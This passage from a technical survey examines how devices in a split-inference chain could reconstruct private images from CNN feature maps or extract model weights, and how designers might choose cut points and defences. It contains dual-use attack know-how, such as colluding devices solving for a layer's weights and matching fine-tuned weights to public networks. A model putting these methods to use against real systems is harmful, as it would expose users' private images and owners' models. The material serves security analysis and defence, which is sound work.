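A classifier correctly labelled 71.3% of the images FIA-Flow reconstructed from the first stage of ResNet-50, 69.8% of those from the third stage, and 36.8% of those from the fourth. With only 128 training pairs, the fourth-stage figure was 27.7%.

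These results suggest that a deep cut is not safe in itself. The older pixel search failed at deep cuts partly because its prior was weak, even though much of the information was still in the map. But some of the improvement is guesswork, because where the map does not determine a detail, the generator fills in a plausible one that may be wrong.

The deep cuts in these experiments also leave at least tens of thousands of numbers, so they don't show how well device 3 could recover a digit from 256 numbers. They don't show what can be recovered after a fully connected layer either. The method of Perera and colleagues, for example, assumes that the features keep the layout of the picture.

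### Why a poor pixel score can hide a serious leak

Many studies report pixel error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, PSNR is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels, where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives 20 dB, and an error of 0.2 gives about 14 dB.

If a reconstruction of a face is perfect except that every pixel is too bright by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, its PSNR is 14 dB, although anyone who knows the person would recognise them. The CIFAR10 pictures that He and colleagues recovered from the sixth convolution layer had a similar PSNR, 13.4 dB, but they called those pictures hardly recognisable.

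A score can also make a reconstruction seem more recognisable than it is. In the later version of their work, He and colleagues count anything above 10 dB as recognisable. An all-black picture already scores about 9.5 dB on MNIST, the usual set of handwritten digits, because most of the pixels are black.

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and usually agrees better with human judgement. But He et al. suspected that both scores understated the leak at one LeNet layer, because the recovered digits had the right shapes but the wrong brightness.

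Blur is a bigger problem. A decoder that minimises squared error learns to output roughly the average of all the pictures that fit the map. The average is blurry, but no pixel is very far off. A sharp picture with an edge slightly out of place has large errors along that edge, so it scores worse even if it is much easier to recognise. The FIA-Flow results for the fourth stage of ResNet-50 show how large the effect can be:

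| Version of the attack | PSNR | Classifier gives the correct label | Description names the same main object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 20.36 dB | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| With one correction step | 20.31 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| With ten correction steps | 19.21 dB | 36.9% | 38.3% |

For the last column, a vision-language model describes the original and the reconstruction separately, then checks whether the main object is the same in both descriptions. The version with the worst PSNR leaks the most by this measure.

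Perera and colleagues found the same pattern in November 2026, when they retrained several attacks under equal conditions on five modern networks, including ConvNeXt, a CNN. On ConvNeXt, their attack had a lower PSNR than FIA-Flow, 20.8 dB against 21.9 dB. But CLIP, a vision model that had no part in the attack, classified 80.6% of their attack's reconstructions the same way as the originals, against 77.5% for FIA-Flow.

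Perceptual distances such as LPIPS are a useful compromise. LPIPS compares two pictures by their features in another network, and a lower value means they look more alike. Scores that rate sharpness without reference to the original can mislead, because a generator can produce a sharp picture of the wrong thing. In tests by Perera and colleagues, the attack with the best such score produced pictures roughly twice as far from the originals, measured by LPIPS, as those from their own attack.

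Class agreement is also a useful measure only when the attacker doesn't already learn the class. A server that runs all the later layers of a classifier does, so it gains nothing from a reconstructed image that reveals only the class. Device 2 doesn't have those layers, and the class may be what its owner wants to learn.

For faces, the relevant measure is whether a person or a face matcher can identify the individual from the reconstruction. *DecoyFace* (2026), a paper on protecting face recognition, cites DRAG and FIA-Flow as evidence that identifiable faces can be recovered from intermediate features. This is plausible, but those studies scored reconstructions on general similarity and object class and did not match faces to identities. A sharp reconstruction could show a convincing face that doesn't match anyone in the system.

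### Which attacks work from the middle of a chain

All of these experiments cut the network once, so the attacker holds every layer after the cut, while a middle device holds only some of them. This makes no difference to the pixel search or the decoder, because both work on the incoming feature map and neither uses the later layers. The result for a given cut applies equally to a server that runs the rest of the network and to a device that runs one layer. Giving devices 3 and 4 to other owners doesn't make device 2's map any harder to reverse. The same is true for DRAG, progressive feature optimisation and FIA-Flow. The attacks depend on whether the owner of device 2 can get the earlier weights, or pairs of pictures and feature maps.

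*How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) treats the attacker's need for the weights as a limit on how practical the search attacks are. Lei and colleagues consider it increasingly reasonable to assume the attacker has them, because many products use published networks unchanged. Which view is right depends on the system. A company that trains its own LeNet and runs conv1 in-house can keep that layer's weights from device 2. But if a company downloads MobileNetV2 and retrains only the last few layers, anyone can download the same early layers.

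A device owner who is also a user can easily collect pairs of inputs and the intermediate data they produce. In a neighbourhood network, for example, a participant can submit a few thousand pictures and record what their device receives. This may be impossible in a factory where only the company's own cameras feed the chain.

The substitute attack works poorly for a single device in a longer chain. He and colleagues extend it to such chains by defining the attacker as every participant from some layer to the last. Device 2 doesn't have conv3 or the fully connected layers, so it can't calculate the labelling error that trains the substitute unless devices 3 and 4 collude with it. Device 4 could build a substitute on its own, but it receives only about 100 numbers, from a layer that has already combined values from across the feature map. According to Lei and colleagues, most later attacks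 of this type assume that the attacker took part in training the network, which the owner of a middle device normally did not.

An owner of device 2 who has no earlier weights, no pairs and no accomplices is therefore in a much weaker position than the attackers in most of these studies. None of the experiments above tested an attacker this limited. It would be risky to count on the owner staying this limited for long, since one leaked copy of conv1 or one account on the service would be enough to change that.

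An outside supplier gets no live feature maps, but it could try to reconstruct any real pictures used to make the feature maps in its test data. The owner can avoid this by making the test data from pictures that aren't private.

In a within-layer split, a device that receives only three of conv1's six channels still has more than two numbers for every pixel. Missing data also doesn't necessarily stop a decoder. The attack in *Position Matters* (2026), aimed at vision transformers, first works out where the received patches belong, then fills in the missing ones with a trained network and only then decodes the picture. Missing patches are not the same as missing channels, so this is only a hint of what an attacker could do. (The choice between kinds of split, and the defences that alter the features, are a separate matter.)

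### Measuring the leak at one device

An owner can test a device before relying on it. The test has to use that device's own feature maps, because published scores come from other networks and images.

1. Run pictures through the deployed network and save exactly what the device receives, including any rounding. In a within-layer split, save only the channels that the device gets.
2. Choose test pictures like those the system will handle, and keep them out of all attack training. *What Your Features Reveal* used 1,000, which is a better model than DRAG's 30.
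3. Give the attacker everything that the threat model allows. Then repeat the test with the early weights as well, even if they are supposed to be secret. The gap between the two results shows how much the protection depends on keeping those weights secret.
4. Run a pixel search wherever the attacker has the weights, and a decoder wherever they can get pairs. Train the decoder on 128 pairs, then on 1,000 and 4,000, to see how quickly the leak grows. For faces or photographs, add an attack with a learned generator. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, warned that little was known about how robust the existing defences were, and the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence of safety.
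5. Find out how much of the score is guesswork. Give the decoder the feature map of a different picture and compare its output with the original test picture. Any similarity comes from the decoder's general knowledge of such pictures. If the attack involves random choices, run it several times on the same map. Details that change from one run to the next are inventions.
6. Score the secret that matters. For faces, see how often a face matcher picks the right person from a gallery. For medical scans, ask a clinician whether the condition is visible. Report SSIM and LPIPS too, so that others can compare the result with published attacks.
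7. Count how many pictures the attack exposes, and look at the worst cases as well as the average. A mean SSIM of 0.3 could come from a set in which every picture is a blur, or from one in which a quarter are almost perfect.
8. Treat the result as a minimum, since a better attack may recover more. Repeat the test whenever the weights, the cut point or the number format changes, and when a stronger attack appears.

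## Choosing where and how to cut

The designer of a split chooses how to divide the network and how many layers the trusted device runs before sending a feature map to another device. Both choices affect how much of the input image the other devices can recover. The Leiden group compared all three kinds of split under a single attack, but its ranking holds only when the attacker taps a link, and changes when the attacker controls a device.

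### The Leiden comparison

Mehrafrooz and colleagues assume an attacker who can listen to one link between two devices. The attacker doesn't know the network's structure or weights, but can book time on the system like any other user, submit their own pictures, and train a decoder on the numbers that cross the link. The researchers trained their decoders on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. They attacked LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and MobileNet and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a 102-class set of flower photographs.

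The attack counted as successful if the network, when fed the reconstruction, gave it the same class as the original picture.

With four devices, the layer-wise split leaked the most and the tile split the least. Mehrafrooz and colleagues attribute this to how much data the attacker gets. In MobileNet, a layer-wise cut after the second layer sends 401,408 numbers over the link. If four devices share that layer's channels equally, each link carries about 100,000. A tile split sends a quarter of the image, or 37,632 numbers.

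The attack also worked less well on deeper layers. It did worse on flowers than on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to the number of classes, because a small error in the picture is more likely to change the answer when there are 102. Guessing alone would also succeed about 10% of the time with CIFAR-10's ten classes, but only 1% with 102.

They then ran MobileNet on two, four and eight devices. Adding devices made the attack less successful against the within-layer and tile splits but made no difference to the layer-wise split, because the link after layer 2 carries the same map however many devices follow. A longer chain may even be less secure, because eight devices have seven links to tap, and if each device runs fewer layers, the first link carries a map from an earlier layer.

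Mehrafrooz and colleagues recommend a tile split over as many devices as possible, perhaps combined with a within-layer split. They also advise running the earliest layers on the same device, so that their outputs never cross a link.

### Why the tile split scores too well

A tile is a block of raw pixels, so anyone who intercepts one can look at it. The Leiden decoder for MobileNet's tiles enlarges a 112×112 tile to the full 224×224 and then applies two convolutions with 3×3 filters. Each output pixel depends on only a 5×5 patch of the enlarged tile, so the decoder cannot fill in the three quarters of the scene that it never received. The network then classifies something like a stretched corner of the picture, so it often gets a different answer. That difference is little evidence of what the attacker has learned.

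Suppose a home camera photographs someone whose face falls entirely inside the upper left tile. An eavesdropper on the link carrying that tile gets a complete, unaltered picture of the face. The test still counts the attack as a failure if the network classifies the stretched tile differently from the whole photograph. With eight tiles, a whole face is less likely to fall inside one of them, but each tile would still have 112×56 pixels, which is plenty for a distant face or a number plate.

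The ranking also omits information that a device owner can see but an eavesdropper can't. In a tile split, every device stores all the weights. In a within-layer split by filters, each device needs every input channel, so its owner receives the whole feature map even though any one link carries only part of it. The Leiden result for within-layer splits therefore applies to a curious device owner only if the designer divides the layer by input channel.

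Two of the findings hold for both kinds of attacker: early layers leak the most, and lengthening a layer-wise chain doesn't help.

### How deep is deep enough

A designer could keep more layers on the trusted device, but needs to know how many. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, argue that the designer should not decide by depth alone. They distinguish feature-level layers, whose outputs still differ from picture to picture, from decision-level layers, whose outputs are nearly the same for all pictures of one class. Reconstructing the input picture should become much harder at the transition between the two.

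Their measure is the within-class radius, the average squared distance between the feature maps of a class and that class's mean map:

R² = (1/N) Σ ‖zᵢ − μ‖²

Here N is the number of pictures in the class, zᵢ is the map of picture i and μ is the mean map. Suppose two pictures of the digit 7 have the maps (1, 3) and (3, 1). The mean is (2, 2) and each map is at a squared distance of 2 from it, so R² = 2, or 1 per number in the map. If the next layer turns the maps into (2, 1.5) and (2, 2.5), R² falls to 0.25, or 0.125 per number. This 87.5% drop leaves much less to tell the two pictures apart.

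The measure comes from a lower bound on H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the picture X that remains once the attacker has the map Z:

H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − (D/2)·ln(2πe·R²/D) − H(Y) − κ

H(X) is the uncertainty about the picture beforehand, D is the length of the map, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class and κ is a correction for rounding. A smaller radius raises the bound. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose, so it suggests where the leak shrinks but doesn't guarantee any amount of protection.

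To find the boundary, the designer runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network, computes R²/D at each candidate layer and looks for the largest percentage drop from one candidate to the next. The designer doesn't have to run an attack or do any extra training. Liu and colleagues compared the result with actual attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 64×64. The networks attacked included VGG19 and IR-152, a deep network with shortcut connections that carry earlier values forward.

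| Network and cut | Numbers sent | SSIM of reconstructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IR-152, block 40 | 16,384 | 0.785 |
| IR-152, block 48 | 16,384 | 0.783 |
| IR-152, block 49 | 8,192 | 0.533 |
| IR-152, block 51 | 8,192 | 0.519 |
| VGG19, depth 17 | 65,536 | 0.809 |
| VGG19, depth 26 | 65,536 | 0.561 |
| VGG19, depth 30 | 32,768 | 0.446 |
| VGG19, depth 39 | 32,768 | 0.253 |
| VGG19, depth 52 | 8,192 | 0.265 |

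In IR-152, moving the cut from block 40 to block 48 gave no extra protection, but moving it one block further made a large difference. The radius rule identified exactly that step. For VGG19, it marked depths 26 to 39, which lie inside the wider range where reconstructions got worse. Cutting past the boundary still didn't make IR-152 safe, because its reconstructions scored above 0.5, and He and colleagues treated only scores below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

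Liu and colleagues also report that decision-level maps give 66% more resistance on average. This figure appears to describe how much an attacker gains from a better attack. It doesn't mean that 66% fewer pictures leak. On IR-152, their strongest improvements to the attack raised PSNR by 1.9 dB at block 40 but by only 0.64 dB at block 50, which is about 66% less. The mean squared pixel error is easier to interpret. Under the improved attack, it was about four times as high at block 50 as at block 40.

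Their decoders didn't use a pre-trained image generator. FIA-Flow, which does, recovered some recognisable pictures even from the last stage of ResNet-50, so the boundary may offer less protection against newer attacks.

#### The boundary moves with the data

Handwritten digits are much easier to reconstruct than CIFAR-10 images from the same VGG19 architecture. At depth 39, CIFAR-10 reconstructions scored 0.253, while digits scored 0.898 and still reached 0.668 at depth 52. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the pictures. Most pixels in a digit are black, and the network keeps extracting features from the rest until much deeper layers. In the bound, H(X) is small, so there is less uncertainty to preserve. This is a problem for the LeNet chain, which has far fewer layers.

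The boundary came earlier for faces, because photographs of the same person look alike. Each class in that experiment was one person, and at deep cuts the reconstructions became a typical frontal face for each class. Such a face may be a poor copy of the photograph and still let the attacker identify the person.

The resources the trusted device needs to reach the boundary also depend on the network. Cutting VGG19 at depth 30 leaves 2.5% of the weights on the trusted device, which takes 2.65 milliseconds to process each picture on a desktop processor. Cutting IR-152 at block 49 leaves 78% of the weights there and takes 16.1 milliseconds and five times as much energy as the VGG19 cut. If privacy matters and the designer hasn't yet chosen a network, it makes sense to prefer one without shortcut connections.

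### Setting a limit on what a device may receive

Some systems set a privacy limit and let software decide where each layer runs. *Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) divides video analysis between ordinary processors and enclaves, which are protected processor areas that other software on the machine can't read. It may place a layer on an untrusted processor only if the layer's input is different enough from the original picture. It picks the fastest placement that meets this condition.

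Serdab treats a feature map as safe to release once each channel is smaller than about 20×20 pixels, a criterion chosen after tests of several similarity scores. The threshold comes from a study in which ten people tried to name the object in 25 layer outputs. Everyone succeeded when the channels were larger than 110×110 pixels. Success fell only slightly at 26×26 to 32×32, then dropped sharply at 12×12 to 18×18. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet reach the threshold only after about 80% of their running time, while AlexNet and ResNet reach it in less than half. With two enclaves and a graphics processor, Serdab ran 3.2 to 4.7 times as fast as a single enclave.

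The rule is simple to apply, but it tests whether a person can recognise an object by looking at the channels, whereas an attacker would run a decoder. The third stage of ResNet-50 outputs 14×14 channels, so Serdab would release them. Yet a classifier recognised FIA-Flow's reconstructions from that stage almost as often as those from the first. A channel's resolution doesn't indicate how many channels there are, and ResNet-50 has 1,024 at this point. In the LeNet chain, the 12×12 channels after pool1 would also pass, although the digits are easy to recover from them.

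#### Limiting the number of channels

In *DistPrivacy*, Baccour, Erbad and colleagues (2020) divide each layer by input channel, so a device receives only some of the channels. They based their limit on the number of channels per device on an actual attack. They trained decoders to reconstruct the private pictures from different numbers of channels, then measured the SSIM of the reconstructions. The attacker had training pictures that resembled the private ones but didn't know the earlier weights. The table shows the scores for the first layer of three networks, each with 64 channels.

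| Channels the attacker has | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The owner chooses the highest SSIM they will tolerate, and the software looks up how many channels each device may receive. For CIFAR-10 and a limit of 0.4, each device may receive eight of the first layer's channels, so the layer needs eight devices. The camera's own device always runs the first and last layers. It also runs the first fully connected layer if the complete feature map entering that layer would exceed the limit. Within these rules, the software searches for a placement with little delay.

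The table also shows that devices can weaken the protection by pooling their channels. In the face system, eight devices with eight channels each keep the score at 0.27, but two of them together have 16 channels and reach 0.66. For cars, the owner would have to give each of 32 devices two channels to stay below 0.4, and any two of those devices could then raise the score from 0.04 to 0.69. For digits, four of LeNet's eight first-layer channels scored 0.28 and all eight scored 0.99, so two colluding devices would undo the protection. *RL-DistPrivacy* (Baccour, Erbad and colleagues, 2022), which uses reinforcement learning to place the layers, keeps the same table and assumes that each device attacks only its own input.

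Even without collusion, the limit may be weaker than it looks, for three reasons:

- **The information is still there.** Eight channels of a 32×32 picture contain about 8,000 numbers, and the picture itself has 3,072. A low score shows that this decoder failed, and an attacker who knows the weights might do much better.
- **Each picture has its own limit.** A fixed camera sends nearly identical frames. If the software gives a device channels 1 to 8 of one frame and 9 to 16 of the next, the device can combine them. Always giving a device the same channels would prevent this.
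- **Devices receive unfinished channels.** When several devices share a convolution by input channel, each sends a partial sum for every output channel. By the formula in *DistPrivacy*, a device responsible for 16 output channels receives 16 partial sums from each sender. With eight senders, that is 128 arrays. The experiments gave the attacker only the finished channels.

The scheme also needs enough capable devices. In a simulation by Baccour and colleagues, where 70% of the devices were microcontrollers and the rest were Raspberry Pis, the system rejected 29% of requests at a limit of 0.4.

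### Changing the features themselves

Instead of moving the cut, the trusted device can alter the feature map before sending it. The simplest method is to add random noise to every number. This makes the map harder to reverse, but the remaining layers also receive the noisy values, so accuracy falls.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, explain why this works badly for small devices. They quote a formula for the noise needed to meet a given privacy target:

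σ = √( Tr(JᵀJ) / (d·L) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, J measures how strongly each number in the map responds to each pixel, d is the number of input values and L is the leakage the owner will accept. Halving L raises σ by about 41%. A shallow map retains so much of the picture that σ is usually large, and much of the noise hides details that the classifier doesn't need.

InfoDecom removes some of those details first. It divides the picture into 8×8 blocks and converts each block into 64 frequency components, as JPEG compression does. It then discards the strongest components, mostly the low frequencies that carry what people see, and keeps fine texture, which is often enough for a classifier. Training pushes the maps of different pictures closer together while preserving the information needed for the answer. The device adds noise last and needs less of it. Deng and colleagues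 report a better balance of accuracy and privacy than earlier defences, but the method still loses some accuracy.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove a limit on how well any attacker can do. If ξ is the smallest average squared error per pixel value that an attacker can achieve, then

ξ ≥ (1/2πe)·exp(2·H(X|Z)/d)

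Raising the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Z), by one unit per pixel value multiplies this minimum error by e², or about 7.4. Nobody can compute H(X|Z) directly for real pictures, so the method trains the network to raise a lower bound on it. To do this, it groups the maps into clusters, ideally one per class, and penalises the spread within each cluster relative to the added noise. With a single number per map, a spread (variance) of 9 and noise of variance 1, the penalty is ½·ln(10) = 1.15. If training shrinks the spread to 1, the penalty falls to ½·ln(2) = 0.35. The noise then hides most of what distinguishes pictures of the same class, while the classes stay far enough apart to recognise.

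Adding this penalty to existing defences improved their resistance to reconstruction by 12.9% to 48.2% on average, and Xia and colleagues report no further loss of accuracy. But the proof covers only squared error, which can miss a serious leak, and the training bound assumes that the maps form bell-shaped clusters.

Label smoothing is an easier change. It trains the network to give slightly uncertain answers, such as 70% for the correct class instead of 100%. Liu and colleagues found that this made each class's features cluster more tightly at deep layers. At block 50 of IR-152, the SSIM of reconstructions fell from 0.521 to 0.414, while accuracy rose from 90.59% to 90.76%. At block 40 it didn't help, and reconstructions improved marginally.

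All of these methods except plain noise require retraining, so the owner needs the training data and must build new circuits for any FPGA whose weights are fixed in its design. Fresh noise loses its effect if a fixed camera keeps sending the same scene, because averaging 100 maps of that scene cuts the noise to a tenth.

### A cut for the LeNet chain

In the running example, the designer can compare cuts by counting weights and multiplications. The table assumes the usual LeNet-5 sizes for the last layers, with 120 outputs from conv3 and 84 from the next layer. With these sizes, the network has 44,190 weights, excluding the constants added to each sum, and needs 281,640 multiplications per picture. Untrusted devices run everything after the cut, except in the third row.

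| Arrangement | Exposure of the picture | Weights on untrusted devices | Values sent per picture | Multiplications on the trusted device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four tiles | Each device sees at least a quarter of the raw pixels | All 44,190 on every device | At least 784 | Almost none |
| Cut after pool1 | Digit easy to recover | 44,040 | 864 | 31% |
| Two devices share conv2 by input channel; trusted device runs the rest | Low for one device against a weak attack, almost complete if both collude | 1,200 on each | 864 out, 2,048 back | 45% |
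| Cut after pool2 | Probably still recognisable; SSIM was 0.805 just before pooling | 41,640 | 256 | 85% |
| Cut after conv3 | Lower, but only a weak attack has tested it | 10,920 | 120 | 96% |

If the pictures are private and strangers own the other devices, none of these cuts is a good choice. The only layer-wise cut with a reasonable chance of hiding the digit comes after conv3, but by then the trusted device has done 96% of the work and might as well do the rest. If it can't run conv2 in time, the owner should either cut after pool1 and assume that device 2 can read every digit, or retrain the network with noise and measure both the leakage and the accuracy. The owner should share conv2 between two devices only with good reason to believe that they won't collude.

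A company that owns all the boards and only buys in designs can instead choose the cut to limit how much of the model it gives away, as long as the test data contains no private pictures and the circuits have no way to send data out. It makes sense for such a company to contract out conv2 and keep conv3 in-house, because conv2 accounts for 55% of the multiplications but only 5% of the weights, while conv3 accounts for 11% of the multiplications and 70% of the weights.

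## What one device can learn about the model

The owner of a network may care more about the weights than the pictures, since weights can take a lot of data and computing time to train. Suppliers and device owners both start with the weights of their own part of the network. *TensorShield* (2025), a paper on protecting networks on users' devices, points out that a device's owner can usually copy these weights out of its memory. Mohammed and colleagues assume that the owner of a middle device knows only the weights of that part and the feature maps passing through, and doesn't know what the network is for.

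| Device | Weights it holds | Share of the network | What its owner sees for each picture | What its owner has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 0.3% | The picture, 864 values out | All later layers, the answer |
| 2 | 2,400 | 5.4% | 864 values in, 256 out | The task, the answer, every other layer |
| 3 | 30,720 | 69.5% | 256 values in, 120 out | The task, the answer, every other layer |
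| 4 | 10,920 | 24.7% | 120 values in, ten scores out | All earlier layers, the meaning of each score |

Some of this is easy to guess. Device 2's filters span six channels, so the previous layer must have six filters. Its incoming channels are 12×12, the size a 28×28 picture shrinks to after a 5×5 filter and 2×2 pooling. A 14×14 picture and a 3×3 filter without pooling would fit too, but the pictures in the best-known set of handwritten digits are 28×28. If the owner of device 4 can submit pictures, they can submit a 7 and see which of the ten scores goes up.

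### Recovering a layer from both sides

An attacker may be able to get a device's weights without breaking into it. Suppose the owners of devices 2 and 4 collude, and one of them has an ordinary user account. They know what device 3 receives and what it sends. Before any activation function, each of its 120 outputs is a weighted sum of 256 inputs plus a constant, so each output has 257 unknowns. Every picture supplies one equation per output, so 257 sufficiently varied pictures determine the layer. If an activation function sets half the outputs to zero, the colluders need about twice as many pictures.

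They can also copy conv1, the layer on device 1, because they chose the pictures it processes and device 2 receives the results. Pooling hides some of the sums, so they would train the copy on recorded pairs of inputs and outputs instead of solving equations. Two devices and a user account may therefore be enough to copy the whole network. The calculation that assumes an attacker must compromise all four devices is valid only if nobody can see both the input and output of a missing layer. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) lists this kind of reconstruction from several connected devices among the weaknesses of edge systems.

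### What a single device can recover of the earlier layers

An owner of device 2 who acts alone has evidence about conv1's weights, because the incoming feature maps depend on them. The device receives nothing back from the later layers, so the owner has no such evidence about their weights.

The closest experiment on recovering earlier layers comes from split learning, in which a client runs the first layers on private data, a server runs the rest, and the two train the network together. In *UnSplit*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) assumed a curious server that has the architecture of the client's layers but neither their weights nor any similar pictures. The server starts with guesses for both the picture and the weights. It then alternates between adjusting the picture with the weights fixed, as in the pixel search of He and colleagues, and adjusting the weights with the picture fixed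 to bring its own feature map closer to the one it received.

The table gives the accuracy of the resulting copies on new pictures.

| Layers the client keeps | Digits (original 98%) | Clothing (original 88%) | CIFAR-10 (original 71%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

The search uses only the incoming maps, so the owner of device 2 could run it against conv1. But a copy of the early layers can classify pictures only when joined to the later ones, which a split learning server has and device 2 doesn't. In the LeNet chain, a perfect copy of conv1 would give the owner of device 2 a total of 2,550 weights, under 6% of the network.

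Two later attacks on split learning, PCAT and FORA, don't need the client's architecture, according to the review *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025). Erdoğan and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the client's layers to make the feature map depend less on the picture. It made the recovered pictures somewhat worse but didn't protect the weights. In one test on digits, the copy reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the client's own network. Altering the features to protect the pictures may therefore not protect the model.

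The paper's other attack recovered training labels perfectly when the client kept only the last layer. It uses the corrections that the client and server exchange during training. A chain of devices running a trained network doesn't exchange corrections, so the attack doesn't apply.

### Filling in the rest from a public network

To approximate the later layers, an attacker needs a starting point and some of the real network's outputs. The attacker can often get the starting point for free, because many developers download a network trained on millions of general pictures rather than train one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own, smaller collection.

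Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked networks that run partly inside an enclave and partly on an ordinary graphics processor. The attacker works out the private network's architecture, downloads a public network with the same or an equivalent one, and overwrites its layers with any private weights that lie outside the enclave. The attacker then submits pictures to the private network, numbering less than 1% of its original training set, and trains the patched network on the pictures and the labels returned.

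The tests covered five published ways of choosing what to hide, on three networks and four image datasets. The middle column gives the stolen copy's accuracy for one case, a ResNet18 trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The last column compares the stolen copy's accuracy with that of a copy made when the enclave hides everything, averaged over all twelve cases.

| What the enclave hides | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Average relative accuracy |
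| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28× |
| The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92× |
| The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03× |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% | 3.91× |
| A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% | 3.76× |
| Activation layers, with the other weights disguised | 78.5% | 4.28× |
| Everything | 15.4% | 1.00× |

Hiding a small part of the network gave little protection, but the attackers here held far more than device 2 does. They resemble a coalition of every device except the first or the last, with a user account as well. The attacker in the bottom row also started from a public network, but reached only 15.4%. The public network is useful for filling gaps, but with so few labels it doesn't replace the private weights.

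A second experiment comes closer to the case of a device that holds a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues increased the hidden share until the attacker did about as well as one who saw no private weights. On average, the enclave had to do between 82% and 95% of the computation, depending on the method. When it hid randomly chosen layers, it had to hide the whole network in ten of the twelve cases, and the next-largest share tested was 90% of the layers. So seeing a random tenth of the layers can still help an attacker, although the test didn't measure how much. Judged by its share of the computation, device 2 would look dangerous because conv2 does more than half of LeNet's multiplications, but conv2 holds few of the weights.

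The results for within-layer splits are probably worse. A device in such a split has some filters from every layer, so its owner also knows most of the architecture. When the enclave hid the largest weights throughout the network, it had to do 91% of the computation on average. If eight devices share each layer equally, seven-eighths of the weights are hidden from any one of them, and they aren't selected for their importance. (In a tile split, every device has the whole model and there is nothing to approximate.)

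### Recognising the public network

If the CNN is a fine-tuned public network, an attacker who finds out which network it is can download the architecture. Odetola and colleagues' claim that in the real world "it is impossible to get full access to the CNN architecture" therefore doesn't hold for such networks.

The weights of the attacker's own part can reveal which public network the model was fine-tuned from, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. A standard way to compare two lists of weights a and b is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a public filter contains the weights (3, 4) and fine-tuning turns them into (3.1, 3.9), the similarity is 0.9996. Multiplying all the private weights by the same positive number doesn't change the similarity. The owner of device 2 could compare its filters with those of well-known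 networks, and a close match would give them an approximation of every layer they lack.

Researchers have used this resemblance between private and public weights mainly to recover disguised weights. Some enclave designs rescale or reorder private weights, then leave them on the ordinary processor. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the weights disguised by one such design, ShadowNet. *MirageNet* (2026) describes attackers who find disguised weights by their cosine similarity to public ones, then undo the disguise with simple linear transformations to get near-identical copies.

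Researchers are developing similar attacks and defences for language models. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes ArrowMatch, an attack that matches disguised columns of weights to a public model. The inventors of ArrowMatch also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that hides the directions of the columns. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presented an attack on ArrowCloak that needs no queries and no fine-tuning data. These results don't transfer directly to a chain, because device 2 doesn't hold the missing weights, even in disguised form.

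### Training the private part separately

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers fine-tuning the whole network before dividing it, which lets the private data influence every layer. They instead leave the public network unchanged and train small additional layers, called slices, which take values from one public layer and feed results into a later one. The slices and the activation layers run in the enclave, and only public weights remain outside.

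The enclave then did about 5% of the computation on average, and stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as when the enclave hid everything. *TEESlice* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports a figure of 1.32, compared with 3.85 for the best earlier method. Apart from AlexNet, whose accuracy mostly improved, the networks lost 0.34% of their accuracy on average.

The owner of a chain could do something similar by keeping the slices on a trusted device and giving public layers to the other devices. The trusted device would have to exchange feature maps with the others many times per picture, which is quick inside one computer but slow over Wi-Fi. Freezing the public layers and training a private last layer would avoid this traffic, but an existing system of this kind lost 34% of its accuracy on average in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

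### Message sizes and timing

An eavesdropper can learn something about the architecture from the sizes of the messages, without decrypting them. At one byte per value, the messages between the LeNet devices carry 864, 256 and 120 bytes plus some overhead. The eavesdropper can test which common networks, and which ways of splitting them, would produce those sizes.

An eavesdropper can also use the delays between messages to estimate how much computation each device does. If the devices are equally fast, their running times are proportional to the number of multiplications they perform, so device 2 takes about 1.8 times as long as device 1 and five times as long as device 3. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) used the total running time to estimate how many layers a network had, then used an automated search to find a substitute whose test accuracy was within 5% of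 the original's. Network delays would make timing in a chain noisier, but the eavesdropper gets a separate measurement for each device.

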